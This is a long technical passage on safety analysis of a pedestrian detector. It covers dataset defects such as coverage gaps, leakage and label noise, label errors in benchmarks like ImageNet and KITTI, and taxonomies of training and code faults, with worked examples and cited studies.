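If a gap remains, the team can create synthetic images or add a requirement elsewhere in the system. The team also has to tell the certification authority about any gap it cannot close.

The Journal of System Safety paper does not work through a real dataset, so it is unclear whether a data FMEA finds dangerous gaps that a simple count would miss. Its example comes from CV-HAZOP, a computer vision checklist with 1,469 entries, each with a location, a guide word, a consequence and a risk. The four engineers who wrote the paper say each entry would still need the expected effect on the model and, where possible, a probability. A data FMEA would certainly take longer than a count, and Abbaspour and colleagues warn that HAZOP is laborious and depends on expert judgement.

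### Gaps in coverage

A coverage gap is a part of the operating domain for which the dataset has few or no examples. Requiring only a total number of images does not prevent such gaps. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the training and validation data must include at least 10,000 annotated images. They test this requirement at its limit, so 10,000 images pass and 9,999 fail. A dataset of 10,000 images all taken on sunny mornings would pass. To exclude that dataset, the requirement has to specify the condition, for example "at least 1,000 different pedestrians on unlit roads, in at least 20 towns".

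The test set may not reveal the gap either. Developers often split a collection so that the training and test sets have the same proportions of each label and attribute. If the collection has no night images, neither set has any, and the detector can get an excellent score without being tested on one.

Having too few examples of a condition has a similar effect. Suppose the test set shows 20 different people in dark clothing on unlit roads, and the detector finds them all. A detector that misses 14 per cent of such people would still find all 20 about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the detector would have to find about 300 such people without a miss.

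### Duplicates and imbalance

A dataset can also have many images but little variety. A car that waits at a red light for a minute and records ten images a second collects 600 images of the same few people. The model learns little more from all 600 than from the first few, but every one counts towards a target of 10,000 images.

A dataset is imbalanced if some classes or conditions are much more common in it than others. This matters because training usually reduces the average error over all examples. Suppose 98 per cent of the pedestrians in the training data appear in daylight, with an average error of 0.10, and 2 per cent appear at night, with an average error of 0.50. The overall average is 0.108. Halving the error at night brings it down to 0.103, but so does a reduction of only about 5 per cent in the daytime error. The training program has no reason to prefer the first improvement,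 although it would save more lives. (These figures are invented.)

A dataset can be imbalanced without any mistake in data collection. If most driving takes place by day, a dataset that represents driving accurately will consist mostly of daytime images. Representativeness and completeness can therefore conflict. A team can address this by training on extra night images, reporting test results separately for day and night, and then weighting those results by how much the cars drive in each.

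### Spurious correlations

A dataset may contain a correlation that does not hold in the wider world. Suppose the recording cars mostly drove in a city centre, and a zebra crossing appears in 90 per cent of the images with pedestrians and 10 per cent of the images without pedestrians. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the rule "a crossing means a pedestrian" is right 90 per cent of the time. A model that relies on this rule has learned a shortcut, which is a training fault, but the correlation that made the shortcut possible is a defect in the data.

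A test set from the same drives has the same correlation, so the shortcut improves the score. A team can look for such correlations by counting how often each background feature appears with and without a pedestrian, but only for features it thinks to check.

Sometimes people can hardly see the feature a model relies on. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe models that learned to predict pneumonia from one hospital's images but did not work well on another's, because of subtle differences in how each hospital produced its images. Similarly, a car maker that recorded all its night images with one type of camera could produce a detector that depends on that camera.

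### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage gives a model an advantage in testing that it will not have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the correct answers that results from data collection, sampling or processing. They distinguish eight types in three groups: poor separation of training and test data, inputs that the model should not have, and a test set that does not match the situation the developers want to make claims about.

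They first surveyed 22 papers that had found such errors in 294 studies across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The last column of the table gives the number of papers on that list that reported each type of error. The column adds up to more than 41 because some papers reported several types.

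| Type of leakage | Example for the pedestrian detector | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| *Poor separation* | | |
| No test set | The team tests the detector on its training images. | 14 |
| Joint pre-processing | The team copies rare night images before splitting the data, so copies end up in both sets. | 10 |
| Joint feature selection | The team uses the test images to decide which camera channels to keep. | 9 |
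| Duplicates | The same image is in both sets. | 4 |
| *Illegitimate inputs* | The model receives the speed of the recording car, whose driver had already braked for the pedestrian. | 7 |
| *Unsuitable test set* | | |
| Temporal leakage | The team wants to know how the detector will do next year, but tests it on images older than the training data. | 4 |
| Dependent samples | Both sets show the same people on the same street. | 11 |
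| Sampling bias | The team leaves out pedestrians who are hard to see. | 6 |

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include sampling bias, which they acknowledge earlier work did not count as leakage. They include it because it has the same kind of cause as other leakage and also makes the model look better than it is. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team might well file it under representativeness.

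The counts should not go into the occurrence column of a worksheet. The list consists of papers that reported errors, so it is not a random sample. One review of legal studies found problems in 156 of 171, which is almost a quarter of the 648 affected studies. In other reviews, the share ranged from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. The true number of affected studies is probably higher than 648, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The list does show that trained researchers in many fields make these mistakes, so a team should not assume that it has avoided them.

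Most types of leakage inflate the test results without causing the detector to miss anyone, so the team gives the failure a better detection rating than it deserves. An illegitimate input is worse because the model may come to depend on information that is missing when it has to make a prediction. For example, a detector that had learned to look for braking would be useless for deciding when to brake.

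Kapoor and Narayanan note that companies can often find leakage by first using a model on a small scale. For emergency braking, a test driver would have to be on board.

#### Leakage in driving datasets

Driving data are prone to leakage because cars take many images of the same scene and return to the same streets. In one of two investigations that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, researchers looked for test images that closely resembled training images. They used a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar images, and tried the method on the driving datasets KITTI and Cirrus.

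The other investigation concerned nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets for testing models that map the road from sensor data. Both datasets often show the same places in their training, validation and test sets. When the researchers split the data again so that no place appeared in more than one set, the models did significantly worse. Some earlier conclusions about which model designs work best may therefore be wrong.

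Testing on a street that also appears in the training data would probably raise a pedestrian detector's score less than a mapping model's, because the people on the street change. But the lamp posts and shop-window dummies stay where they are, and a detector that has learned to ignore them will produce fewer false detections there than in a new town. Splitting the data by place is a simple precaution, and it also keeps successive video frames in the same set, which a random split of single images does not.

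### Measuring the effect of a defect

Researchers can measure how much a defect matters by adding it to sound data or removing it from faulty data and comparing the results. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2022) applies this test to five published methods of predicting how good an image or video looks to viewers. The researchers rebuilt the methods, mostly from the original code, and got scores far below the published ones. When they added the leakage errors they suspected in the originals, they reproduced the published scores in four of the five cases, which is strong evidence that those errors had inflated the scores.

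Kapoor and Narayanan examined studies claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Four of the 12 papers they reviewed had leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

Lower-quality data does not always harm the model. Abbaspour and colleagues cite studies in which developers compressed images heavily without a measurable loss of accuracy, and in some cases moderate compression helped by removing noise. They recommend comparing a model trained on the original data with one trained on the compressed data. They also recommend testing rare, dangerous situations separately, since the average can stay the same while results for those situations get worse. A worksheet needs these separate tests more than the overall comparison. For example, compression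 may hardly affect the image of a pedestrian in sunlight but erase the faint outline of one in a dark coat.

### How defects get into the data

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines why teams end up with bad data, which measurements of this kind don't explain. It draws on interviews with 53 people who develop AI for areas such as health, farming and road safety. Of these, 23 were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

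The Google researchers were looking for "data cascades", in which a problem with data leads to further problems later. They found that 92 per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3 per cent two or more in a single project.

| Type of cascade | Share of interviewees | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness in the physical world | 54.7% | Developers train on clean data, but the data in use are messy. |
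| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Developers interpret data from a field they do not know. |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | The people who collect the data have other priorities or little training in data work. |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Nobody records what the data mean. |

In one project, developers trained eye-disease models on images without blemishes, and the models failed on images with small specks of dust. In another, a team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrols disputed the locations. Most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data, a coverage gap that the patrols might have pointed out before the team trained the model. The slowest cascades took two to three years to become apparent.

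These percentages describe people's recollections, so they are not rates for datasets or projects. Sambasivan and colleagues found many of the interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, and only four worked in public safety, the group that included self-driving cars. The differences between regions also depend on very few people. Conflicting rewards affected 8 of the 14 African interviewees (57.1 per cent) and 2 of the 16 American ones (12.5 per cent).

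The four types are more useful as prompts for the cause column when a team analyses its own data collection as a process. For the missing night images, the team might ask whether anyone who knows about night-time accidents helped plan the drives, and whether the drivers' pay depended only on distance, which would have given them little reason to look for difficult streets after dark.

#### Data smells

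Small irregularities in a dataset can also point to careless handling. Foidl, Felderer and Ramler (2022), in *Data Smells*, compiled a catalogue of 36. They borrowed the term from programming, where a "code smell" is a sign of poor practice that may cause trouble later. They sorted the smells into three categories:

- *Believability smells* are implausible values. For example, an age of 999 probably means that somebody did not know the age.
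- *Understandability smells* are unusual or ambiguous formats, such as the time "08:00" on a 12-hour clock without "a.m." or "p.m.".
- *Consistency smells* are different ways of writing the same thing, such as "Doctor Hill" and "Dr. Hill".

Even a small smell can cause large problems. If one number among ten thousand is stored as text, the software that loads the table may treat the whole column as text, and later calculations will fail.

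Foidl and colleagues collected the smells from research papers, websites and data-quality tools, and wrote programs to detect some of them. They ran these on 246 datasets from Kaggle, a website for sharing data, and counted a column as smelly if it had at least one smell. Only three datasets had no smelly columns. In 120 there were three to five, and in 45 there were more than ten. (Their total of more than 42 billion rows is probably a mistake, since they had a little over 2,000 columns and the longest had about 8.4 million rows.)

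These results show that smells are common, but not that they do much harm, because Foidl and colleagues did not train models on the datasets to measure the effect. They expect many false alarms, and someone has to judge whether each alarm matters, so they recommend checking for smells during development or on stored data, not in a running system.

The catalogue covers only tables of numbers, dates and text, so it applies to the table that records when and where each image was taken, but not to the detector's images themselves. If the team reads "08:00" as eight in the evening when the car was recording in the morning, it will count daytime images as night images and may cancel night drives it still needs.

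## What kinds of labelling error are there?

Wrong labels can cause a model to learn the wrong outputs even when the dataset covers every road and season in the operating domain. Researchers call these errors *label noise* and classify them by what the chance of an error depends on, while people who check datasets usually sort them by what is wrong with the label.

### Uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

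Suppose annotators sort small images from street scenes into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". A *noise transition matrix* shows how often they get each class wrong. Each row is a true class, and each entry is the probability that an image of that class gets the label at the top of the column. (These figures are invented.)

| True class | Label "pedestrian" | Label "no pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
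| Pedestrian | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| No pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, define entry T(i, j) of the noise transition matrix as the probability of label j when the true class is i. Some papers swap the rows and columns, so a team should check the definition before copying numbers.

- *Uniform noise* affects all classes equally. With K classes and an error rate of ε, each correct label has probability 1 − ε and each wrong one ε ÷ (K − 1).
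- *Class-dependent noise* varies with the true class. In the matrix above, annotators overlook 8 per cent of pedestrians but rarely label anything else as one.
- *Input-dependent noise* varies with the individual image, so every image has its own matrix. Annotators might find 99 per cent of pedestrians in sunlight but only 40 per cent of those in dark coats on unlit roads.

Wei and colleagues studied real errors by paying three people to label each of 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. All three agreed on only 60.27 per cent of the images. About 18 per cent of single labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03 per cent. Statistical tests showed that the errors depended on the image as well as its class. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, had reached the same conclusion about another real dataset. Researchers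 still usually assume that noise depends only on the class. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) notes that this assumption works in practice even where the noise may vary between images.

#### Why input-dependent noise can do the most harm

A model can learn the right answer from noisy labels as long as the correct label is still the most common one among similar images. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated what share of labels can be wrong before an ideal classifier fails. With ten classes and uniform noise, the limit is 90 per cent. When 80 per cent of labels are wrong, for example, the correct label still has a share of 20 per cent, while each of the nine wrong labels has about 9 per cent. If all the errors in a class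 go to the same wrong class, the limit falls to 50 per cent.

With input-dependent noise, most labels for one kind of image can be wrong even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the training data wear dark coats on unlit roads, and annotators miss 60 per cent of them. These missed pedestrians are only 1.2 per cent of the total, but the detector learns that such figures are usually background.

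Oyen and colleagues also trained small neural networks on artificial data. In the worst case, accuracy fell significantly with only 10 to 20 per cent of the labels wrong. That case is not very realistic, because the errors were concentrated on the clearest examples, which human annotators are least likely to mislabel. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) suggests that errors on ambiguous inputs may do less damage to overall performance. But overall performance is the wrong measure when the ambiguous inputs are critical to safety, such as images of people in the road at night.

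Input-dependent noise is also the hardest to detect. A team can estimate the matrix above by carefully relabelling a random sample, but it cannot estimate a separate matrix for every image this way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that such matrices are unidentifiable, so they assume that similar images have similar matrices. Programs that search for wrong labels usually look for images where a trained model's prediction differs from the label. If annotators consistently overlook dark coats, the model may learn to overlook them too, and the program will not find these errors.

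### Errors in images with one label

When each image has a single label, the label can name the wrong class, the image can show several valid classes, or none of the classes may fit. If the only classes are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", an image that shows both has no single correct label, and neither does an image of a dog.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) published the best-known count of these errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. A program compared each dataset's labels with a model's predictions and flagged the most doubtful examples. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, and chose between the original label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted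 an error if fewer than three workers supported the original label.

On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The table shows the results for the 5,440 flagged images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Workers' verdict | Images |
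|---|---|
| The original label is correct | 2,524 |
| Wrong class: the model's suggestion is correct | 1,428 |
| Both labels are valid | 597 |
| Neither label is valid | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

The 2,916 errors are 5.8 per cent of the 50,000 images tested. Experts later reviewed a sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16 per cent of them, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20 per cent. More than half of these problem images had several valid classes, and only 3.2 per cent of the sample had a clearly wrong class. Anyone quoting the 20 per cent should therefore say that it includes images with several valid classes.

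### Errors in boxes

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four types of labelling error in object detection. The last column shows how each type affects a test of the pedestrian detector.

| Label error | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box ("drop") | A pedestrian behind a parked car has no box. | A correct detection counts as false. |
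| Spurious box ("spawn") | A box marks someone whom a bus now hides completely. | The detector seems to miss a pedestrian. |
| Wrong class ("flip") | A cyclist has the label "pedestrian". | The correct class counts as wrong. |
| Badly placed box ("shift") | The box covers only a pedestrian's head and shoulders. | A well-placed box counts as badly placed. |

Schubert and colleagues' program ranks possible errors by the loss, the measure of disagreement between model and label that developers use in training. They checked the 200 highest-ranked cases in each of several test sets. In the driving dataset KITTI they found 96 label errors, of which 75 were spurious boxes and none were missing boxes. In COCO they found 50 errors, including one missing box. When they restricted the search to places without a label, they found 125 missing boxes in COCO. The mix of errors that such a program finds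 depends heavily on how it searches, so it should not be entered in a worksheet as the mix in the dataset.

Relabelling the images gives a better estimate of the errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from KITTI, COCO, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. Annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. The table gives the errors in the original labels as percentages of the original number of boxes. The first figure in each cell covers all objects that probably belong to the class. The second covers only objects at least 40 pixels high with a class probability of at least 0.8.

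| Dataset | Missing box | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 2.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 / 7.3 | 21.0 / 9.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| KITTI | 57.4 / 2.4 | 18.1 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 1.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

The first figures support Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that missing boxes are the main problem, but by the stricter count badly placed boxes are more common in every dataset except Cityscapes. Many of the missing boxes in KITTI are also not mistakes, because the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled in regions they marked as "don't care". The comparison has no category for spurious boxes, so it doesn't show how common they are.

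Programs that search for label errors do much worse on these real errors than on simulated ones. The best method in the comparison ranked a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. On COCO, it found 51 per cent of the errors, and 38 per cent of its warnings were correct. A search program can save work, but a team can't use it to show that a dataset is clean.

### Errors in automatic labels

Many teams use a model to label the data or to suggest labels for people to confirm. Northcutt and colleagues found that datasets with more automated collection generally had more errors than carefully curated ones, but they did not isolate the effect of automatic labelling.

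*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Four models labelled CIFAR-10 images that the researchers had degraded with blur, fog, noise and similar effects. Between 8.3 and 75.0 per cent of the labels were wrong, depending on the effect and its strength. The errors were systematic. Severe noise often led the models to choose "frog", and blur often led them to choose "cat". Because the researchers degraded the images on purpose, these are not error rates for ordinary automatic labelling, but the experiment shows that a model's labelling errors can concentrate on certain conditions and classes.

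This would be a serious problem for the pedestrian detector if the team used an older detector to label new night images. The old detector would leave out the people it fails to detect, and the new one would learn from the incomplete labels.

Having people confirm a model's labels only partly solves the problem. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tended to accept a class that was already on the screen. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the proposed class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points, although there was no such effect in KITTI. These suggestions came from other annotators, but people may well treat a model's suggestions the same way. Confirming boxes also doesn't catch objects the model missed, such as a pedestrian, because they have no box to check.

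### Mistakes, disagreement and unclear instructions

Annotators may dispute a label because one of them made a mistake or because the image is ambiguous. An annotator who overlooks a clearly visible pedestrian has made a mistake, and would probably admit it on a second look. But careful annotators with the same instructions may disagree about whether a dark shape 60 metres away is a person or a post. Collecting more labels helps to distinguish the two cases, because other annotators will outvote a mistake but continue to disagree about an ambiguous image.

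Developers can record such disagreement in a *soft label*, which gives each class a probability based on the annotators' answers. If 7 of 11 annotators see a pedestrian, the soft label gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.64. A team that keeps only the majority's answer loses the record of the 4 who disagreed.

Faults in the instructions are harder to find by voting. If the instructions don't say how to label people pushing bicycles, the gap shows up as disagreement between annotators. But if the instructions wrongly exclude these people, annotators may all agree on a label that is wrong for the car's purpose. KITTI, for example, has a separate class for people who are sitting. A team that trains its detector only on the "pedestrian" class would get no examples of someone sitting on the kerb, even if every annotator followed the rules.

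Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tried to reduce this ambiguity when they checked the pedestrians in KITTI. Besides asking "Is the object a pedestrian?", they asked whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. They then multiplied the probability of "human" by the probability of "standing, walking or running". Values of 0.95 and 0.60, for example, give 0.57, and the team can see that the doubt is about the activity rather than whether a person is there. They found that at least 18 per cent of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed.

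On a worksheet, these are three separate causes with different remedies. A second annotator can catch mistakes, soft labels preserve disagreement, and faulty instructions call for new ones and for relabelling the data. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which lists 18 annotation errors in car perception, traces inconsistent labels to human variability and gaps in guidance. In the ML FMEA, these causes belong under the ground-truth step added in 2026.

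### Wrong labels in a test set

Suppose a test set has two classes, 3 per cent of its labels are wrong at random, and a model is right 98 per cent of the time. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label, which happens when both are right (0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506) or both are wrong (0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006). The model appears to be right 95.1 per cent of the time, so its apparent error rate is more than twice the real one.

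For a true accuracy a and a label error rate e, the general formula is:

apparent accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a.

Random label errors make all good models look worse, but they don't systematically change the models' ranking as long as the error rate e is below one half.

The formula does not apply if the model and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the model gets 2 per cent of the images wrong, and the annotators gave those images the same wrong labels. The model then matches 99 per cent of the labels, although only 98 per cent of its answers are correct.

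Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they compared 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels left the ranking on the whole test set largely unchanged. But on the images whose labels were clearly wrong, correction moved NASNet from 1st place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last place to 1st. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images made up about 9 per cent of the test set instead of 2.9 per cent. One possible reason is that larger models learn the annotators' habits more closely. The selection of images may also have contributed, because a label counted as clearly wrong only if workers accepted the one suggested by a ResNet-50 model.

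In the 2026 relabelling, the rankings were again mostly stable, except on KITTI. There, the detector RT-DETR led Grounding DINO by 78.5 to 29.2 on the original labels but trailed it by 27.3 to 39.4 on the new ones. RT-DETR had been trained on KITTI's original labels, including their "don't care" regions, so the reversal probably reflects the labelling rules as much as any mistakes.

A labelling defect can therefore affect two columns of the detector's worksheet. If annotators overlooked people in dark coats in the training images, the missing boxes are a cause of missed pedestrians. If they also overlooked them in the test images, the "detection of failure" entry is wrong too, because the separate night test will not count those misses. It will also penalise a better detector for finding those people. The team should not give this failure a good detection rating until someone has relabelled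 a sample of the night images without seeing the old boxes. If there is too little money to correct both sets, Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting the test labels first.

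## What faults arise when a model is built and trained?

A team with good images and correct labels can still end up with a poor detector. Sometimes the cause is a mistake the team can find and correct, such as a wrong setting or a line of code that mixes up the dimensions of an image. In other cases nobody did anything wrong, but the model learned something that doesn't work on the road. The team can usually only measure and limit these failures.

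### Mistakes in code and settings

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) lists 92 types of fault, in five classes, that developers meet when they build neural networks with the software libraries TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. The team read 477 discussions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 582 fixes and problem reports from GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 examples, so about three-fifths of the evidence comes from people's recollections. The table gives examples of these classes for the pedestrian detector.

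| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's type, size and layers | The network has too few layers to recognise small, distant figures. |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of the data | The program loads the dimensions of each image in the wrong order. |
| Training | Settings, preparation and quality of the data, testing | The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is too high. |
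| GPU usage | The graphics processors that do the calculations | Data get lost on the way to a processor. |
| API | The commands that a library offers | A developer leaves out a necessary command. |

(A tensor is a block of numbers, such as an image.)

The written sources and the interviews differed greatly in the faults they covered. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the written material and 5 times in the interviews. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the written material, probably because forum users cannot solve that problem. Of the list's 92 fault types, 27 came only from the interviews. A catalogue based only on forum posts is therefore likely to miss many of the faults that matter most to a safety engineer.

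Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers whether they had met each of 15 categories of fault. For 13 of the categories, at least half said they had. The share ranged from 95 per cent for problems with training data to 24 per cent for missing, redundant or wrong layers. Of those who had met problems with training data, 61 per cent called them critical and 78 per cent said they took a lot of effort to fix.

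The survey is good evidence that the categories are relevant, but not that the list is complete. The percentages don't belong in the occurrence column, because they show the share of developers who had ever encountered a problem, not the share of projects that have it. Thirteen of the 21 developers were personal contacts of the researchers.

### The same bugs in another scheme

Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, found 970 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub fixes for five libraries, and classified each by type, root cause and effect. On average, more than 66 per cent of the bugs in the forum posts crashed the program. A crash during training is a nuisance for developers, but it leaves no finished detector to put in a car. Silent bugs are more dangerous because the program keeps running. One developer interviewed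 by Humbatova and colleagues had loaded data with the dimensions in the wrong order without causing a crash.

The two studies would file the same bugs in different places.

| Bug | Humbatova and colleagues | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuitable optimiser keeps accuracy at 55 per cent | Training | Root cause: structure inefficiency |
| A wrong layer makes the program crash | Model | Root cause: incorrect model parameter or structure |
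| An image has the wrong shape | Tensors and inputs | Type: data bug before the image enters the model, data flow bug afterwards |
| A new library version rejects an old command | Left out as ordinary programming | Root cause: API change |

(The optimiser is the rule that calculates each adjustment to the parameters.)

Humbatova and colleagues sorted faults by what needs correcting. Islam and colleagues adapted their root causes from an earlier study of TensorFlow, and two of these causes differ mainly in whether they lead to a crash or to poor performance. Using both on a worksheet would put part of the effect in the cause column, so Humbatova and colleagues' scheme fits better. But their scheme leaves out API changes, so a team that updates its libraries during a project also needs a row for those.

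Islam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between forum posts and GitHub fixes for most root causes, and conclude that the patterns are similar. But with only five libraries, the test can easily miss a large difference. API changes caused 9 per cent of the TensorFlow bugs in the forum posts but 58 per cent of those on GitHub. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often a new project will have bugs caused by API changes.

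### Newer lists

Many recent models use attention, a mechanism that calculates how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, collected 555 faults in such models and tried to fit them into existing lists. About 28 per cent matched a category from Humbatova and colleagues, and 20 per cent were ordinary programming errors. Jahan and colleagues created seven new categories for the remaining 52 per cent. The largest covers faults in masking, the step that hides parts of the input from the model. None of the 384 faults they checked from older kinds of network fitted the new categories.

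The 52 per cent partly reflects how they searched, since their keywords included "attention" and "transformer", and partly how much detail they wanted from a category. In one of their examples, a language model fails to update the positions of new words and silently produces corrupted output. They place this bug under "Model" in the older taxonomy and "logic error" in Islam and colleagues' scheme, but object that neither label helps anyone find it. A team whose detector uses attention should add the new categories to its prompts.

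Other new lists cover more specialised software. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) sorts bugs by five phases of programming a system that spreads work over many processors. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) starts from 13,602 documented faults in 40 agent systems, but few are likely to apply to a pedestrian detector.

### Detecting silent mistakes

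A worksheet can treat a mistake in code or settings as a discrete cause, because correcting the mistake removes the cause. But the team first has to notice the mistake. The tool TrainCheck checks new training runs against rules it derives from runs known to be good. According to *torchtest2* (2026), TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares training on many processors with a trusted run on one. This tool detected 14 silent bugs, three of them new, in Megatron-LM, a framework for training large models.

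These results are encouraging, but both tools need a sound run to compare against. If the developers chose the wrong loss from the start, the reference run will probably have the same mistake.

### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

A team can check its controls by inserting a fault on purpose and seeing whether anyone notices. Programmers call this mutation testing. DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool for neural networks, can make 24 kinds of change to the training program or data, such as replacing some labels or lowering the learning rate, and then retrains the model. Its designers derived the changes from studies of real faults, including the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues.

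In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) compared DeepCrime's changes with 305 faults from five published collections. DeepCrime could fully simulate only 20 per cent of them. The share rises to 43 per cent without two collections it was unlikely to match, one of tensor-shape faults and one of programs written directly in TensorFlow. Even these figures assume that someone applies DeepCrime repeatedly to reproduce faults with several parts, since it makes one change at a time.

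The collections of real faults also have problems. Only 47 of the 305 faults used the original code and fix with data that were both original and realistic. In one case, a developer had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised accuracy from 10 to 95 per cent. The published fix also made changes nobody had suggested, to the batch size and two other parts of the model. Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce the 90 most suitable faults and succeeded with 49. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) reports that only nine faults from one of these collections were still usable after checking.

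Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured the resemblance for 86 real faults. They trained each correct, faulty and DeepCrime-altered version five times. For each test input, they calculated the share of runs in which the correct version was right and the other version was wrong. With *m* as this share for the mutant and *f* for the real fault, they defined two measures, summed over all test inputs:

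coupling strength = Σ min(*m*, *f*) ÷ Σ *m*

overlap = Σ min(*m*, *f*) ÷ Σ max(*m*, *f*)

The overlap is the IoU applied to errors instead of boxes. Suppose three test images have *m* values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and *f* values of 0.4, 0.4 and 1. The coupling strength is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 0.67, but the overlap is only 0.8 ÷ 2.2, or 0.36, because the mutant never fails on the third image.

Most of DeepCrime's kinds of change had a median coupling strength between 0.5 and 0.6, and the median overlaps were about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepCrime's changes resembled real faults more closely than those made by DeepMutation++, a tool that alters a model after training. An overlap of 0.25 is still low, and the values were lower for faults in the data than for faults in the program. Mutation testing can therefore show that a test set misses an obvious fault, but catching every mutant is not enough to justify a good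 detection rating.

*Deep4ge* (2026) is a newer and much larger collection, with 14,227 training runs in seven fault categories. The same caution applies to it because its framework also inserts the faults artificially.

### Failures without a mistake

#### Overfitting

A detector that overfits its training images might memorise that a pedestrian stands in front of a certain shop window without learning what pedestrians look like. Developers look for this by comparing the error on the training images with the error on a separate validation set. (These figures are invented.)

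| Passes through the training images | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 4% | 6% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 9% |

The team should stop after about 20 passes. If it continues to 80 despite these results, the overfitting is an ordinary mistake. Humbatova and colleagues list the number of passes among the settings developers get wrong. A smaller network may also help. One developer they interviewed got better results after halving the number of layers in a model.

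Even after 20 passes, the validation error is 2 percentage points higher than the training error. The worksheet should therefore treat overfitting as a tendency. Testing on independent images limits how much overfitting can go unnoticed, but the validation set is not independent enough because the team used it to decide when to stop training.

#### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) explains that networks tend to learn easy features that are enough for a correct answer, such as the background, and may neglect the features of the object itself. A network can then give a different answer for the same object in different surroundings.

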